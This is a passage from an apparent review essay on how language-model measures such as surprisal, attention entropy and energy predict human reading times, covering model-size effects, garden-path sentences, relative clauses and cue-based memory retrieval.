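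The evidence that reading time rises linearly with surprisal is much stronger than the evidence for why it does, because mechanisms other than the belief updating Levy describes would produce the same relationship. Smith and Levy describe one in which readers process a word in small pieces, such as the two syllables of "candy", and process each piece faster the more predictable it is. The word's probability is the product of the pieces' probabilities, and its processing time is the sum of their times. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total time approaches a logarithmic function of the word's probability as the number of pieces grows, for almost any rule relating a piece's predictability to its processing time.

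### Better models, worse predictions

If surprisal theory is right, better language models should predict reading times better, since their probabilities should be closer to those of an experienced reader. Studies up to about 2020 compared fairly weak models, including small neural networks and models based on word-sequence counts, and found that the models with the lowest perplexity fit reading times best.

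Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite among larger models. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, five of GPT-Neo and eight of OPT, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They measured how much each model's surprisal improved a regression on the self-paced reading times in Natural Stories and on the Dundee eye-tracking data. In all three families and both corpora, the smallest model gave the largest improvement, and the fit got steadily worse as models grew and their perplexity fell. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and corpus. The agreement with Dundee is reassuring because the original release of Natural Stories had misaligned reading times. Shain and colleagues found a similar pattern. Surprisal from GPT-2 Small fit human reading significantly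 better than surprisal from GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters.

Within a model family, larger models had lower perplexity but fit the reading times worse. Prediction accuracy alone doesn't explain this decline, because at similar sizes the OPT models generally had lower perplexity than the GPT-2 models and also fit the reading times better.

To find the words responsible, Oh and Schuler then sorted words by part of speech and sentence structure and looked for the groups where the larger models' errors grew fastest. They grew fastest for names, followed by other nouns and adjectives. On these words, the largest models' surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest models', and the regressions predicted reading times that were too short. A large model gives "Presley" a probability of almost 1 after "Elvis", but people take longer to read famous names than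 ordinary nouns such as "singer".

Because a large model's surprisals are smaller overall, the regression assigns more milliseconds to each bit. This also makes the predicted times too long for words such as "would" and "could", which get similar surprisals from small and large models.

### Rare words, memory and word sequences

A large model may have memorised too much text to predict words as a human reader would. Oh and Schuler cite research in which larger GPT-Neo models could reproduce more of their training text word for word. Memorised text should help a model most with rare nouns and adjectives, since a reader may never have seen the phrase they appear in.

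Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, develop this into an argument about two kinds of memory. Their case for long-term memory starts with the amount of text models learn from. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model trained on that much text can finish the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers can't do. The evidence includes an experiment in which some extra training on biology and physics textbooks made models better at predicting how people with the relevant expertise read, but too much made them worse. This is what one would expect if the models first matched the experts' knowledge and then exceeded it.

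The argument from short-term memory is that transformers have lossless access to earlier words and people don't. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to one. People also read a repeated passage faster, but the speedup is much smaller than it would be if they remembered the passage word for word. Several research groups have weakened the models' memory, either by showing them only the last few words or by making them attend more to recent ones. The fit to reading times improved in most of these studies. These experiments are better evidence than the comparison of model sizes because they change a model's access to context without changing its size or training data.

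Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer another explanation. They suggest that reading times in ordinary text mostly reflect the simple statistics used by n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short sequences. A unigram model uses only the word's frequency, a bigram model uses the previous word, and a trigram model uses the previous two. Transformers learn these statistics in that order, then learn subtler patterns that, if Michaelov and Levy are right, would make their surprisals less like human reading times.

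Their argument is based on timing. People usually look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to start preparing the next eye movement well before it happens. Michaelov and Levy calculate that the brain starts preparing to leave a word at most 450 milliseconds after the eyes first landed on the word before it. At that point the N400 response to the earlier word is still under way, and the slower brain responses associated with fitting a word into its context have not begun. The eyes often have to move on before the reader has worked out what the sentence so far means, so only a shallow prediction can guide them.

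To test the idea, they calculated n-gram surprisals from corpora of up to trillions of words and correlated them with eye-tracking data from the Provo corpus. Unigrams and bigrams generally correlated best with reading times, and each longer sequence did worse. They then examined copies of transformers from three families, saved at many points during training. For each copy, they calculated how closely its surprisals followed bigram surprisals and how closely they followed gaze durations. Across the copies in each family, these two measures correlated at .97 to .99, both in Provo and in a corpus of 14 people reading a novel. Among the Pythia models, the fit to reading times peaked after about 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens of training, close to when the models most resembled bigrams and trigrams.

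These are simple correlations between surprisal and reading time, without the usual controls for word length. Since rare words tend to be long, part of the advantage of unigram and bigram surprisal may come from length. The very high correlations across saved copies are also weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise and fall at about the same points in training will correlate strongly. A good fit between bigram surprisal and reading times does not show that readers keep track of bigrams. Levy made this point in 2007 about an earlier bigram result: under surprisal theory, a reader with a full grammar would also be sensitive to the previous word, and the bigram effect disappeared in an experiment that carefully controlled how predictable the words were to people.

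The memory and n-gram explanations both predict that cutting off a model's view of distant words will help, but they differ over the N400. If large models were poor guides to human prediction simply because they have too much knowledge and memory, they should also predict the N400 badly. Michaelov and Levy cite recent work, including a 2026 paper by Michaelov and Bergen, in which stronger models predicted the N400 better. This favours the idea that the reversal is related to how soon the eyes move on, though superhuman knowledge probably accounts for much of the trouble with names.

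### Surprisal for a reader who forgets

Lossy-context surprisal, the theory that Futrell and colleagues developed before most of these results, gives the same pattern a more general basis. Ordinary surprisal theory assumes that readers predict each word from everything they have read. Futrell and colleagues assume that readers predict it from *r*, an imperfect memory of the context, and that difficulty is the average surprisal over the memories a reader might be left with:

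difficulty(*w*) ∝ average over *r* of −log *p*(*w* | *r*)

To predict the next word, readers first infer what the forgotten parts of the context probably were. More common contexts are easier to reconstruct, so readers predict more accurately after them.

"She threw the letters that her brother had sent from Spain out" is awkward because "out" belongs with "threw" but comes long after it. Ordinary surprisal theory wrongly predicts that a longer gap makes "out" easier to read, since the word becomes more predictable the longer a reader waits for it. If "out" has a surprisal of 1 bit for a reader who remembers "threw" and 8 bits for one who has forgotten it, a 1/4 chance of forgetting gives an expected difficulty of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 8 = 2.75 bits. If a longer gap raises that chance to 1/2, the expected difficulty rises to 4.5 bits.

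As readers forget the context, a word's difficulty moves, on average, towards what its frequency alone would predict. If they forget distant words first, the nearest words keep most of their influence, and reading times will resemble what a bigram model predicts. Michaelov and Levy's results are therefore what we would expect from readers who use rich knowledge of language but remember the context poorly.

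The theory also explains why forgetting depends on the language. English speakers reading clauses nested inside clauses tend to lose track of how many verbs are still to come. German and Dutch speakers manage the same structures in their own languages, where verbs often come at the end of a clause, but have the same trouble as English speakers when they read English. This makes sense if readers fill gaps in memory with whatever is common in the language they are reading. The theory's weakness is that researchers must choose how memory fails. A memory of a word can't become more accurate with time unless later words supply new information, but this limit still leaves researchers a good deal of room to fit the data.

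### What a frontier model's surprisal can be used for

Surprisal from a frontier model is an unreliable guide to how hard people will find a text. It will be too low for names, facts, technical phrases, well-known quotations and anything that repeats, which is often where readers need the most help. GPT-2 Small is a better choice despite its age. Oh and Schuler recommend that researchers include surprisal from a small model whenever they test whether another signal predicts reading times. A weak surprisal baseline could make the other signal look more useful than it is.

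The largest model in these comparisons is GPT-3, from 2020. Current frontier models have learned from more text and predict it better, so their surprisals probably fit human reading times even less closely, although companies have also changed how they train them. Surprisal computed from a large model's middle layers may avoid part of this problem.

Surprisal is still a reasonable measure of the frontier model's own difficulty. If the model gave "Tupelo" a high probability, the word was easy for it to predict.

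### Garden-path sentences

Garden-path sentences are the hardest test for surprisal theory, because the slowdown is large and seems to come from repairing a mistake. One example from the data Yoshida and colleagues used is "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm". The verb "attacked" can appear with or without an object, and most readers first take "the lamb" as its object. But "remained" needs a subject, and the only candidate is "the lamb", so the reader has to reinterpret "the lamb" as the start of the main clause. A comma after "attacked" would have prevented the mistake.

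Surprisal theory predicts a slowdown here without a separate repair process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "lamb" a reader gives a probability of 0.95 to the wrong analysis and 0.05 to the right one. The word "remained" is impossible under the wrong analysis and has a probability of 0.01 under the right one, so its overall probability is 0.0005 and its surprisal is 11 bits. With the comma, the right analysis is certain, so "remained" has a probability of 0.01 and a surprisal of 6.6 bits. The ambiguity therefore adds 4.3 bits, which is the surprisal of the right analysis. At 4 milliseconds per bit, the predicted slowdown is about 17 milliseconds.

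GPT-2 Small makes almost the same prediction. For sentences of this type, its surprisal implied a slowdown of 18 milliseconds at the word after "remained", only 15 percent of the human slowdown of about 120 milliseconds. At 4 milliseconds per bit, surprisal could account for the human slowdown only if readers had given the right analysis a probability of about one in a billion, which is hard to believe of a construction that people eventually understand.

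Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) established the shortfall by estimating how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time on ordinary words, then applying that rate to garden-path sentences. The models correctly predicted that readers would slow down, but greatly underestimated how much. Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on a far larger scale, with self-paced reading times from about 2,000 people, including several hundred for each sentence. According to Yoshida and colleagues' summary of the results, surprisal predicted only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown.

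Converting each bit of surprisal into more milliseconds of reading time would not solve the problem. Readers slow down most for sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", less for those with "attacked", and least for those like "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm". GPT-2 assigns the highest surprisal to the "attacked" sentences, and no single conversion rate can correct that order.

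Many researchers concluded that processing garden-path sentences requires something beyond prediction, such as reanalysis, which discards one structure and builds another. Oh and Linzen suggest instead that transformers are hard to mislead because they have enough memory to keep several possible structures available at once. On that view, the model's low surprisal would accurately reflect how little difficulty the sentence caused.

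### What the existence proof rescues

Van Schijndel and Linzen acknowledged a gap in the argument for reanalysis. Existing models might fail to predict the full slowdown because their probabilities differ from people's, and no one can test every possible model. In April 2026, Yoshida and colleagues exploited this gap by training GPT-2 further on human reading times until its surprisal accounted for most of the slowdown.

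They tried to rule out trivial solutions. No ambiguous verb appeared in both the training and test sentences, and neither did any word where they measured the slowdown. They also penalised changes in the rate of milliseconds of reading time per bit of surprisal. In early trials without this penalty, training lowered surprisal on ordinary words, which raised the rate and inflated the predicted slowdown. For the final test, they took the rate from ordinary sentences that the same participants had read.

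The models seem to have learned something more general than a list of difficult words. After training only on sentences like the one with "fed", GPT-2 Small's predicted slowdown rose from 10 to 52 milliseconds for the type with "found" and from 18 to 49 for the type with "attacked". The first prediction nearly matched the human slowdown of about 50 milliseconds, but the second was still well below the human figure. Training on all three types also improved the model's fit to reading times in three corpora of ordinary text, and its predictions put the three types in the same order as the human data.

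These results show that a neural network can account for most of the garden-path effect through surprisal alone, without losing its fit to ordinary reading. The failure of existing models is therefore no longer good evidence that surprisal cannot explain the effect. But the new probabilities came from the same kind of data they were meant to explain, and the model became worse at predicting text, with its perplexity on Natural Stories rising from 53 to 80. We have no independent evidence that human readers' expectations match these probabilities, and the experiment does not rule out reanalysis as an explanation.

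It also makes the theory harder to test. Cotterell proved that some set of probabilities will match practically any pattern of difficulty, and Yoshida and colleagues have now shown that ordinary training can find such probabilities in an important case. But when they tried this training on the extra difficulty of certain relative clauses, which most researchers attribute to memory, even the best model, GPT-2 Large, captured only 22 percent of the effect. Across the three model sizes, the training also mostly worsened the fit to ordinary text, though not for GPT-2 Large on two of the three corpora.

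Yoshida and colleagues propose two ways to make surprisal theory testable again. Researchers could restrict which models count, for example by allowing only those that learn from a human-sized amount of natural text. A failure would then count against the theory. Or they could take the theory to claim that readers hold several analyses in mind with the probabilities it gives them, and look for these in the brain. Under that stricter interpretation, surprisal and reanalysis become competing explanations, because a reader who already holds the right analysis doesn't need to build it. The first proposal seems easier to carry out, since it needs no new way of measuring the brain, but researchers would have to agree on the restrictions before seeing which models succeed.

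### Surprisal as the model's own error

A token's surprisal, −log *p*(token), is also the model's loss on that token. Developers train a language model by showing it text and adjusting its parameters to reduce this loss. High surprisal therefore means by definition that the model predicted the token badly, and comparing it with human readers can't make it a better or worse measure of that.

That the model does more work on surprising tokens is a separate hypothesis. Surprisal and work are only loosely connected even during training, when errors change the model's parameters. The correction starts at the scores the model gave to each possible token, and for the token that appeared, its size is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If *p* falls from 1/8 to 1/64, surprisal doubles from 3 bits to 6, but the correction at that point grows by only an eighth, from 0.875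 to 0.984. When people use the finished model, its parameters usually stay fixed, so there is no correction.

Levy's derivation suggests that extra work in a transformer might appear as larger changes in its internal vectors. If these vectors represent something like beliefs about the sentence, a surprising word should change them more than an expected one. But a word's surprisal is fixed before the model begins to process that word, so researchers can't use it to test whether this happens. They have to examine the attention weights and vectors that the model computes after receiving the word.

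## Attention entropy: effort as difficulty of retrieval

Attention entropy measures how evenly an attention head spreads its weight over the current and earlier tokens. It is zero when one token gets all the weight and highest when every token gets the same share. Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis proposed in 2021 that attention entropy could stand for a kind of effort, because a head with diffuse attention resembles a reader who is unsure which earlier word to recall.

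### Cue-based retrieval

People can keep only one to three items in the focus of attention, so a reader who reaches a verb often has to recover its subject from memory. According to the theory of cue-based retrieval, the verb supplies cues, such as "subject" and "animate", and the reader's memory compares them with the features of all stored items at once and returns the best match. If several items match some of the cues, they compete, and the reader may be slower or recall the wrong one. Psychologists call this similarity-based interference.

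*If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with an experiment by Van Dyke. People read "was complaining" more slowly after "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous" than after "the resident who was living near the dangerous warehouse". In the slower version, "warehouse" is the subject of its own clause, so it matches one of the cues readers use to find the subject of "was complaining".

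An attention head works in a similar way. Its query vector corresponds to the cues and the key vectors of earlier tokens to the features of the stored items, and the head compares the query with all the keys in parallel. The model learns its own features, whereas theorists have had to choose them by hand. For example, a reader at the verb "cut" may look for something that can cut, but nobody has a principled list of all such features.

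The parallel is imperfect because retrieval in the theory returns one item, while an attention head returns a weighted blend of every token it attends to. People also take longer to retrieve an item when others compete with it, but a head does the same amount of computation whether its weights are concentrated or spread out. Attention entropy can therefore represent competition between memories, but it doesn't measure how much computation the head does.

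### Calculating the entropy

If *a*(*i*, *j*) is the weight that a head gives to token *j* while processing token *i*, the attention entropy at token *i* is

*H*(*i*) = −Σⱼ *a*(*i*, *j*) · log₂ *a*(*i*, *j*)

Several of the works discussed below print this formula without the minus sign, which would make every value negative.

The raw entropy can be misleading. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its weight to the first token of a text and 0.05 to each of four later words. The entropy is 1.12 bits. If the head instead gives 0.8 to the first token and 0.2 to one of the four words, the entropy is 0.72 bits. The two values are fairly close, even though the remaining weight is spread evenly over four words in the first case and falls on a single word in the second. If we drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, the values become 2 bits and 0 bits.

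The first token is a problem because it is often an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of weight but contributes little to the output. Softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still assign its weight to some token. Sinks are often the same tokens that carry massive activations. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, cite earlier work by Kobayashi and colleagues on special tokens, such as the marker GPT-2 uses to separate documents. These tokens attract high weights, but the vectors the head retrieves from them have a length close to zero.

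Norm-weighted attention corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector the head retrieves from that token, then rescaling the products to sum to one. If the first token's vector in the example is a hundredth as long as the others, the entropies become 2.16 and 0.24 bits, almost as far apart as when we dropped the token.

Entropy can rise with position in the text, so Oh and Schuler use normalised attention entropy. They leave out the weight on the current token, rescale the remaining weights, and divide the entropy by its maximum, log₂(*i* − 1). A head that spreads its weight evenly over the earlier tokens then scores 1 anywhere in the text. Without these adjustments, their regressions gave no coherent result. The normalisation doesn't remove a sink at the start of the text, so it works best combined with norm weighting.

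### Subjects, verbs and distracting nouns

Ryu and Lewis first tested the idea on agreement between subjects and verbs. In "The slogan on the posters were designed", the verb is wrong because the subject, "slogan", is singular. Readers slow down at such errors, but less when a nearby noun is plural, as "posters" is here. Cue-based retrieval can explain this. At "were", the reader searches memory for a plural subject. "Slogan" is the subject and "posters" is plural, so each matches one cue. A reader who retrieves "posters" by mistake doesn't notice the error and has no reason to slow down.

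Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, examined a single GPT-2 head that specialises in linking verbs to their subjects. Its attention was more diffuse when the distracting noun matched the verb in number, as the theory predicts. Ryu and Lewis (2022), in *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, report the same pattern for 120 sentences from published experiments. It appeared in both ungrammatical sentences and grammatical ones such as "The slogan on the poster was designed", where both nouns are singular.

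Human readers don't follow this pattern. In grammatical sentences, a matching noun raises the head's entropy but has no reliable effect on reading times. In ungrammatical ones, it also raises the entropy, but people read faster. Reading time therefore doesn't simply increase with entropy. Ryu and Lewis reply that the effect on entropy in grammatical sentences is small when they combine all the heads. This accounts for the reading times in grammatical sentences better than for the faster reading in ungrammatical ones.

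GPT-2's surprisal matched the human data more closely. A matching noun lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by about 3 bits but did not affect the surprisal of the correct verb. The model might have learned part of this effect from writers' mistakes, since people sometimes write "were" after phrases like "the slogan on the posters". In a preliminary count, Ryu and Lewis found such errors about twice as often with a matching noun as without one, which would account for about 1 of the 3 bits. They suspect that similar nouns interfere with the model's predictions as well as its attention. If so, surprisal already includes part of what attention entropy measures.

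### Ordinary text

A single head is enough to study one grammatical relation, but studying ordinary text requires an entropy value for every word. Ryu and Lewis averaged entropy over many heads and added it to a regression that also used surprisal to predict the Natural Stories reading times. Higher entropy predicted slower reading only on the following word, and they suggested that readers connect a word to earlier ones slightly after identifying it. The timing of this effect is doubtful because the release of the reading times they used was later found to be misaligned with the text by one word.

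Oh and Schuler used all 12 heads in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, because that layer feeds directly into the prediction. Besides normalised entropy, they tried three measures of the shift in attention from one word to the next. The first was the change in normalised entropy, and the second was the Manhattan distance, which adds up the size of the change in each token's weight. If a head moves from weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens to weights of 0.1 and 0.9, its entropy stays the same, but the Manhattan distance is 1.6 out of a possible 2. The third, the earth mover's distance, also takes into account how far along the text the weight moves.

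They then tested the best entropy measure and the best distance measure on held-out data, in regressions that already included word frequency and GPT-2 surprisal. The table gives the increase in reading time per standard deviation of each measure, next to the effect of surprisal in the same regression.

| Reading data | Attention measure | Its effect | Effect of surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced | Normalised entropy | 6.87 ms | 2.56 ms |
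| Natural Stories, self-paced | Manhattan distance | 6.59 ms | 2.82 ms |
| Dundee, eye-tracking | Normalised entropy | Not significant | 4.22 ms |
| Dundee, eye-tracking | Manhattan distance | 1.05 ms | 3.81 ms |

Both measures used norm-weighted attention, which generally improved the predictions. The measures had a correlation of about .9 in both corpora. On Natural Stories, adding entropy improved a regression that already included distance, but adding distance did not significantly improve one that already included entropy. Distance was also larger at nouns that end a subject, where a reader moves on to the predicate.

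These effects look large, but they may come partly from how Oh and Schuler handled words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. They added up the tokens' values, so a word with three tokens gets roughly three times the entropy of a word with one. Words with several tokens are often rare and slow to read. The regressions include length and frequency, but these predictors may not fully correct for the number of tokens.

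Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, averaged the tokens' values instead. On Natural Stories, people then read faster where norm-weighted entropy from GPT-2's last layer was higher, the opposite of the expected effect. This measure improved the log-likelihood by only 12, compared with 561 for surprisal. Their regressions also lacked controls for previous words, among other differences, so the averaging may not fully explain these results.

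In their results for the eye-tracking part of the UCL corpus, attention entropy from all of GPT-2's layers improved the log-likelihood by 421, compared with 153 for surprisal. But people again spent less time on words with higher entropy. Log-likelihood improves whichever way the effect runs, so a measure can predict reading times well even when its effect contradicts the theory that motivated it. In the self-paced readings of UCL sentences, the effect ran in the expected direction but was small.

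### A model with one retrieval per word

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so if each performs a retrieval, the model performs 144 per token. Theories of human memory allow for one or two. In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, Timkey and Linzen (2023) built a model closer to these theories, a recurrent network with a single attention head. The network reads one word at a time and passes a summary forward, and the head can look back only at earlier words. They trained 15 copies on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. Ten of these also learned to label each word's grammatical role, which made the head attend to a verb's subject more often.

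One test of the model used sentences from a human experiment. People judge "The drawer with the knife really cuts" to be more acceptable than "The drawer with the handle really cuts", although a drawer can't cut, because a knife is the kind of thing that cuts. Making the second noun plural similarly makes a wrong plural verb seem more acceptable, and in people the two effects add up. The test used a simpler measure than entropy, the subject's share of the attention that the head gave to the two nouns. A low share should mean that people often retrieve the wrong noun and miss the error.

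The head reproduced both effects and the way they add together, but their sizes differed from those in people. When the second noun matched in neither number nor meaning, people rejected the sentence 75 to 90 percent of the time, yet the subject got only 53 to 56 percent of the attention. Timkey and Linzen found that the head often attended broadly to many earlier words, which they suggest may be the best way to predict the next word. The head also reacted more strongly to number than to meaning, while people showed no such difference. The same model's surprisal did not react more strongly to number.

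When Timkey and Linzen re-examined GPT-2, one of the heads that Ryu and Lewis had identified showed interference from plural nouns but not from plausible ones like "knife". Another showed the opposite. Both heads link verbs to subjects, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on which one they picked.

Limiting a model's memory doesn't always make it better at predicting human reading times. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, trained small transformers with several kinds of restricted attention and compared their surprisals with six reading corpora. Some restrictions weakened attention to distant tokens, while others depended on the words in between. In one of the latter, each token can take only from the weight left over by nearer tokens, so if two tokens would each take half, the nearer gets 0.5 and the farther 0.25. Restrictions that depended on the intervening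 words fit reading times best, which is consistent with interference mattering more than distance, but none fit significantly better than an ordinary transformer. Thamma and Heilbron (2026), in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, found that transformers with a fading memory learned language better but predicted reading times worse. These results weaken the argument that surprisal predicts reading times poorly mainly because transformers remember too much.

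### Memory for phrases

Readers may retrieve whole phrases instead of single words. Yoshida and colleagues tested this with Transformer Grammar, a model that generates a sentence together with its syntactic structure. When the model reaches the end of a phrase, it combines the phrase into one vector. In "the blue bird sings", the model at "sings" can attend to the vector for "the blue bird" but no longer to the three separate words. An ordinary transformer attends to the words individually.

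They trained both models on the same newspaper text and compared their normalised attention entropy on Natural Stories, with surprisal from both models among the controls. Transformer Grammar's entropy improved the log-likelihood by 96.3, against 35.2 for the ordinary transformer. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy added 2.9 milliseconds to the time spent on a word with Transformer Grammar and 1.8 with the ordinary transformer, out of an average of 335. Using both entropies was significantly better than using either alone. Transformer Grammar did better mostly at verbs, where a reader needs to find the subject. The ordinary transformer did better at possessive pronouns such as "his", where a reader needs to find the person the pronoun refers to.

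Yoshida and colleagues also separated interference from decay, the extra difficulty of retrieving something from further back in the text. When they added a measure of distance to the same regression, Transformer Grammar's entropy kept its effect of 2.9 milliseconds, while distance had an effect of about 0.3 milliseconds. This is the best evidence from ordinary text that attention entropy reflects competition between items in memory, but it has weaknesses. Like Oh and Schuler, Yoshida and colleagues summed values over a word's tokens. They also gave Transformer Grammar the correct structure of each sentence, which a reader halfway through can't yet know, though a version with several candidate structures gave similar results.

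The evidence that combining phrases into single vectors helps is weaker. A version that received the same structure but kept the words separate improved the log-likelihood by 86.3, compared with 96.1 for the full model under the same controls. Results varied enough between training runs that this difference could be due to chance.

### Relative clauses

Relative clauses are the best case for adding a measure of memory to surprisal. As in the earlier example of the reporter and the senator, people read "called" more slowly in the object relative "the firemen that the residents called" than in the subject relative "the firemen that called the residents". By the time readers reach "called" in the object relative, they already know which construction it is, so the verb is no more surprising than in the subject relative. But they have to retrieve "the firemen" from memory when "the residents",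 which also names people, comes in between.

Surprisal does predict difficulty earlier in the clause. The word "the" after "that" is unexpected because subject relatives are more common, and readers also have trouble with this noun phrase. In Ryu and Lewis's 2022 results, GPT-2's surprisal was higher in object relatives than in subject relatives at "the", but the same at the verb. Attention entropy over all heads was higher in object relatives at the verb and lower at "the". Each measure thus explains one of the two places where people slow down. According to Dotlačil and Takmaz, a 2025 paper by Ryu and Lewis confirmed that attention entropy distinguishes the verbs and surprisal doesn't.

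Relative clauses also affect how long people take to read the verb that follows them. *STRUCTURALCOST* (Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset made to measure this, in which 475 people read about 40,800 sentences in total. Each version of a sentence has the same subject and verb, with different words between them. The table shows the average reading time at the main verb and illustrates the versions with one set of sentences. The last column gives the largest slowdown predicted by surprisal from any of four language models.

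| Words between "violinist" and "leaves" | Mean time | Slowdown | Largest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 490 ms | – | – |
| in the large orchestra | 512 ms | 22 ms | 1.0 ms |
| that followed the conductor | 539 ms | 49 ms | 0.0 ms |
| that the conductor followed | 583 ms | 93 ms | 2.0 ms |
| that followed the conductor that worked in the orchestra | 504 ms | 14 ms | −0.2 ms |
| that the conductor that the whole orchestra admired followed | 553 ms | 63 ms | 1.7 ms |

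Nusbaumer and colleagues made these predictions by estimating the milliseconds per bit of surprisal from Natural Stories. The neural models' surprisal was somewhat higher after an object relative than after a subject relative of the same length, so it captured part of the order of difficulty, but it predicted almost none of the slowdown. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

Distance alone doesn't explain the human times either. Three of the versions have four words between subject and verb, yet their slowdowns range from 22 to 93 milliseconds. People were also faster after two relative clauses than after one, which a simple account of memory load would not predict. Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that readers may adapt to the construction within the sentence, but some readers may also have stopped trying to understand the sentence. A few very slow readings also inflate the means.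 The median time after a single object relative was 45 milliseconds longer than with no intervening words, about half the difference in means.

STRUCTURALCOST would be a good test for attention entropy because the verb is the same in every version and the number of competing nouns varies, but Nusbaumer and colleagues' main analyses cover only surprisal. A useful measure would have to rise after object relatives and then fall when a second clause is added.

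### Energy and the sign of entropy

Dotlačil and Takmaz looked for one measure that could predict both slowdowns in relative clauses. They used NRGPT, a language model that applies the same block of computation six times instead of a stack of different layers. Each token has an energy, a single number that depends on its vector and on the tokens before it. Low energy is supposed to mean that the token fits its context well. Each iteration moves the vector in a direction that should lower the energy, although in the trained model the energy doesn't always fall. Models of this kind descend from Hopfield networks, a classic model of memory in which a partial cue settles into a stored pattern.

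The test used 24 pairs of sentences like the ones about the firemen. At the verb, surprisal didn't differ significantly between the two clause types (*t* = 0.1), but energy at the fifth iteration was 55 units higher for object relatives (*t* = 15.3). At "the", both surprisal and energy were higher for object relatives. Energy predicted difficulty at both words, while attention entropy predicted it only at the verb.

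The puzzle is that higher attention entropy lowers the energy. For a single head, leaving out scaling factors, the part of the energy that comes from attention is

attention energy = −ln Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ) = −(average score + attention entropy)

Here *s*ⱼ is the score for how well earlier token *j* matches the query, and the average weights each score by its attention weight. Entropy is in nats. The invented scores below illustrate the formula.

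| Scores of four earlier tokens | Average score | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79 | 0.26 | −4.05 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.39 | −2.39 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 3.93 | 0.78 | −4.71 |

When no token matches well, as in the second row, the attention is diffuse and the energy is high. The poor match raises the energy by more than the greater entropy lowers it. NRGPT's results show the same pattern. At the verb, the weaker match added 50.6 units, the greater entropy subtracted 3.9, and the feed-forward part of the model added 8.7, for a net increase of about 55.

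Energy and attention entropy can therefore both be higher at a difficult verb, but they measure different kinds of difficulty. In the third row of the table, two tokens match the query equally well, which is interference in cue-based retrieval theory. The entropy is higher than in the first row, but the energy is lower, as if the extra match made retrieval easier. Energy is better understood as a measure of how poorly the contents of memory match the current query. Dotlačil and Takmaz suggest that the average score might also predict reading times in ordinary transformers, but nobody seems to have tested this.

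The result at the verb has a more basic problem. Dotlačil and Takmaz predict a word's reading time from the energy at the word before it. The word before "called" is "that" in the subject relative and "residents" in the object relative, so some of the 55 units may reflect the difference between a plural noun and a word like "that". The model also hasn't received the verb yet, so this energy can't reflect a retrieval that the verb triggers. Comparing the energy at the verb itself would avoid both problems.

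The results also depend on the iteration. At the sixth iteration, energy no longer distinguished the clause types in either place. Dotlačil and Takmaz chose the fifth and sixth iterations by inspecting relative clauses, where energy levels off at the fifth before a larger jump at the sixth. In ordinary text, fifth-iteration energy predicted slower self-paced reading in both Natural Stories and UCL, while sixth-iteration energy had the wrong sign. In the UCL eye-tracking data, sixth-iteration energy was a much better predictor, and fifth-iteration energy had the wrong sign for gaze duration. Until someone explains why the sign changes, energy can't serve as a single measure of reading difficulty.

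### Whether diffuse attention costs the model anything

Attention entropy has a clear meaning only for a head whose function is known. Averaging over all heads avoids having to choose one, but it treats every head as equally important. Ryu and Lewis cite work showing that researchers can remove two thirds of a transformer's heads without harming its performance, so an average over all 144 may mostly reflect heads that the model barely uses. Using only the last layer can miss the step where the model connects the verb to its subject, which may happen several layers earlier.

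A large weight also doesn't prove that a token influenced the output. Oh and Schuler cite Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper "Attention is not explanation" on this point. Norm weighting accounts for cases where the vector a head retrieves is close to zero, but not for cases where later layers ignore or cancel what the head retrieves. The vectors also mix as they pass through the layers. By the last layer, the vector at "residents" may contain a lot of information about "firemen", so a head that attends to "residents" might be retrieving either. For similar reasons, Ryu and Lewis warned in 2021 against treating attention weights as probabilities of retrieval.

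Even if attention weights did show what the model retrieves, diffuse attention might not be a sign of difficulty. A verb's meaning depends on its subject, its object and often much else, and a head that attends to all of them may predict the next word better than a head that attends to only one. Researchers could test this by comparing attention entropy at a word with the model's surprisal at the next word, which this attention helps predict. The studies above instead compare entropy with human reading times, and Oh and Schuler's correlations of about .3 to .4 between attention measures and GPT-2 surprisal use the surprisal of the word the model has just received.

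In 2022, Ryu and Lewis proposed a more direct experiment, in which researchers change the attention weights and measure how the model's surprisal changes. A researcher could take sentences with two competing nouns and make the relevant heads concentrate on the correct one. If the model's predictions improved more than in sentences without a competitor, the diffuse attention was harming them, much as interference harms a reader. If the predictions got worse, they depended on information from both nouns.

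## Activation norms and movement: effort as size of change

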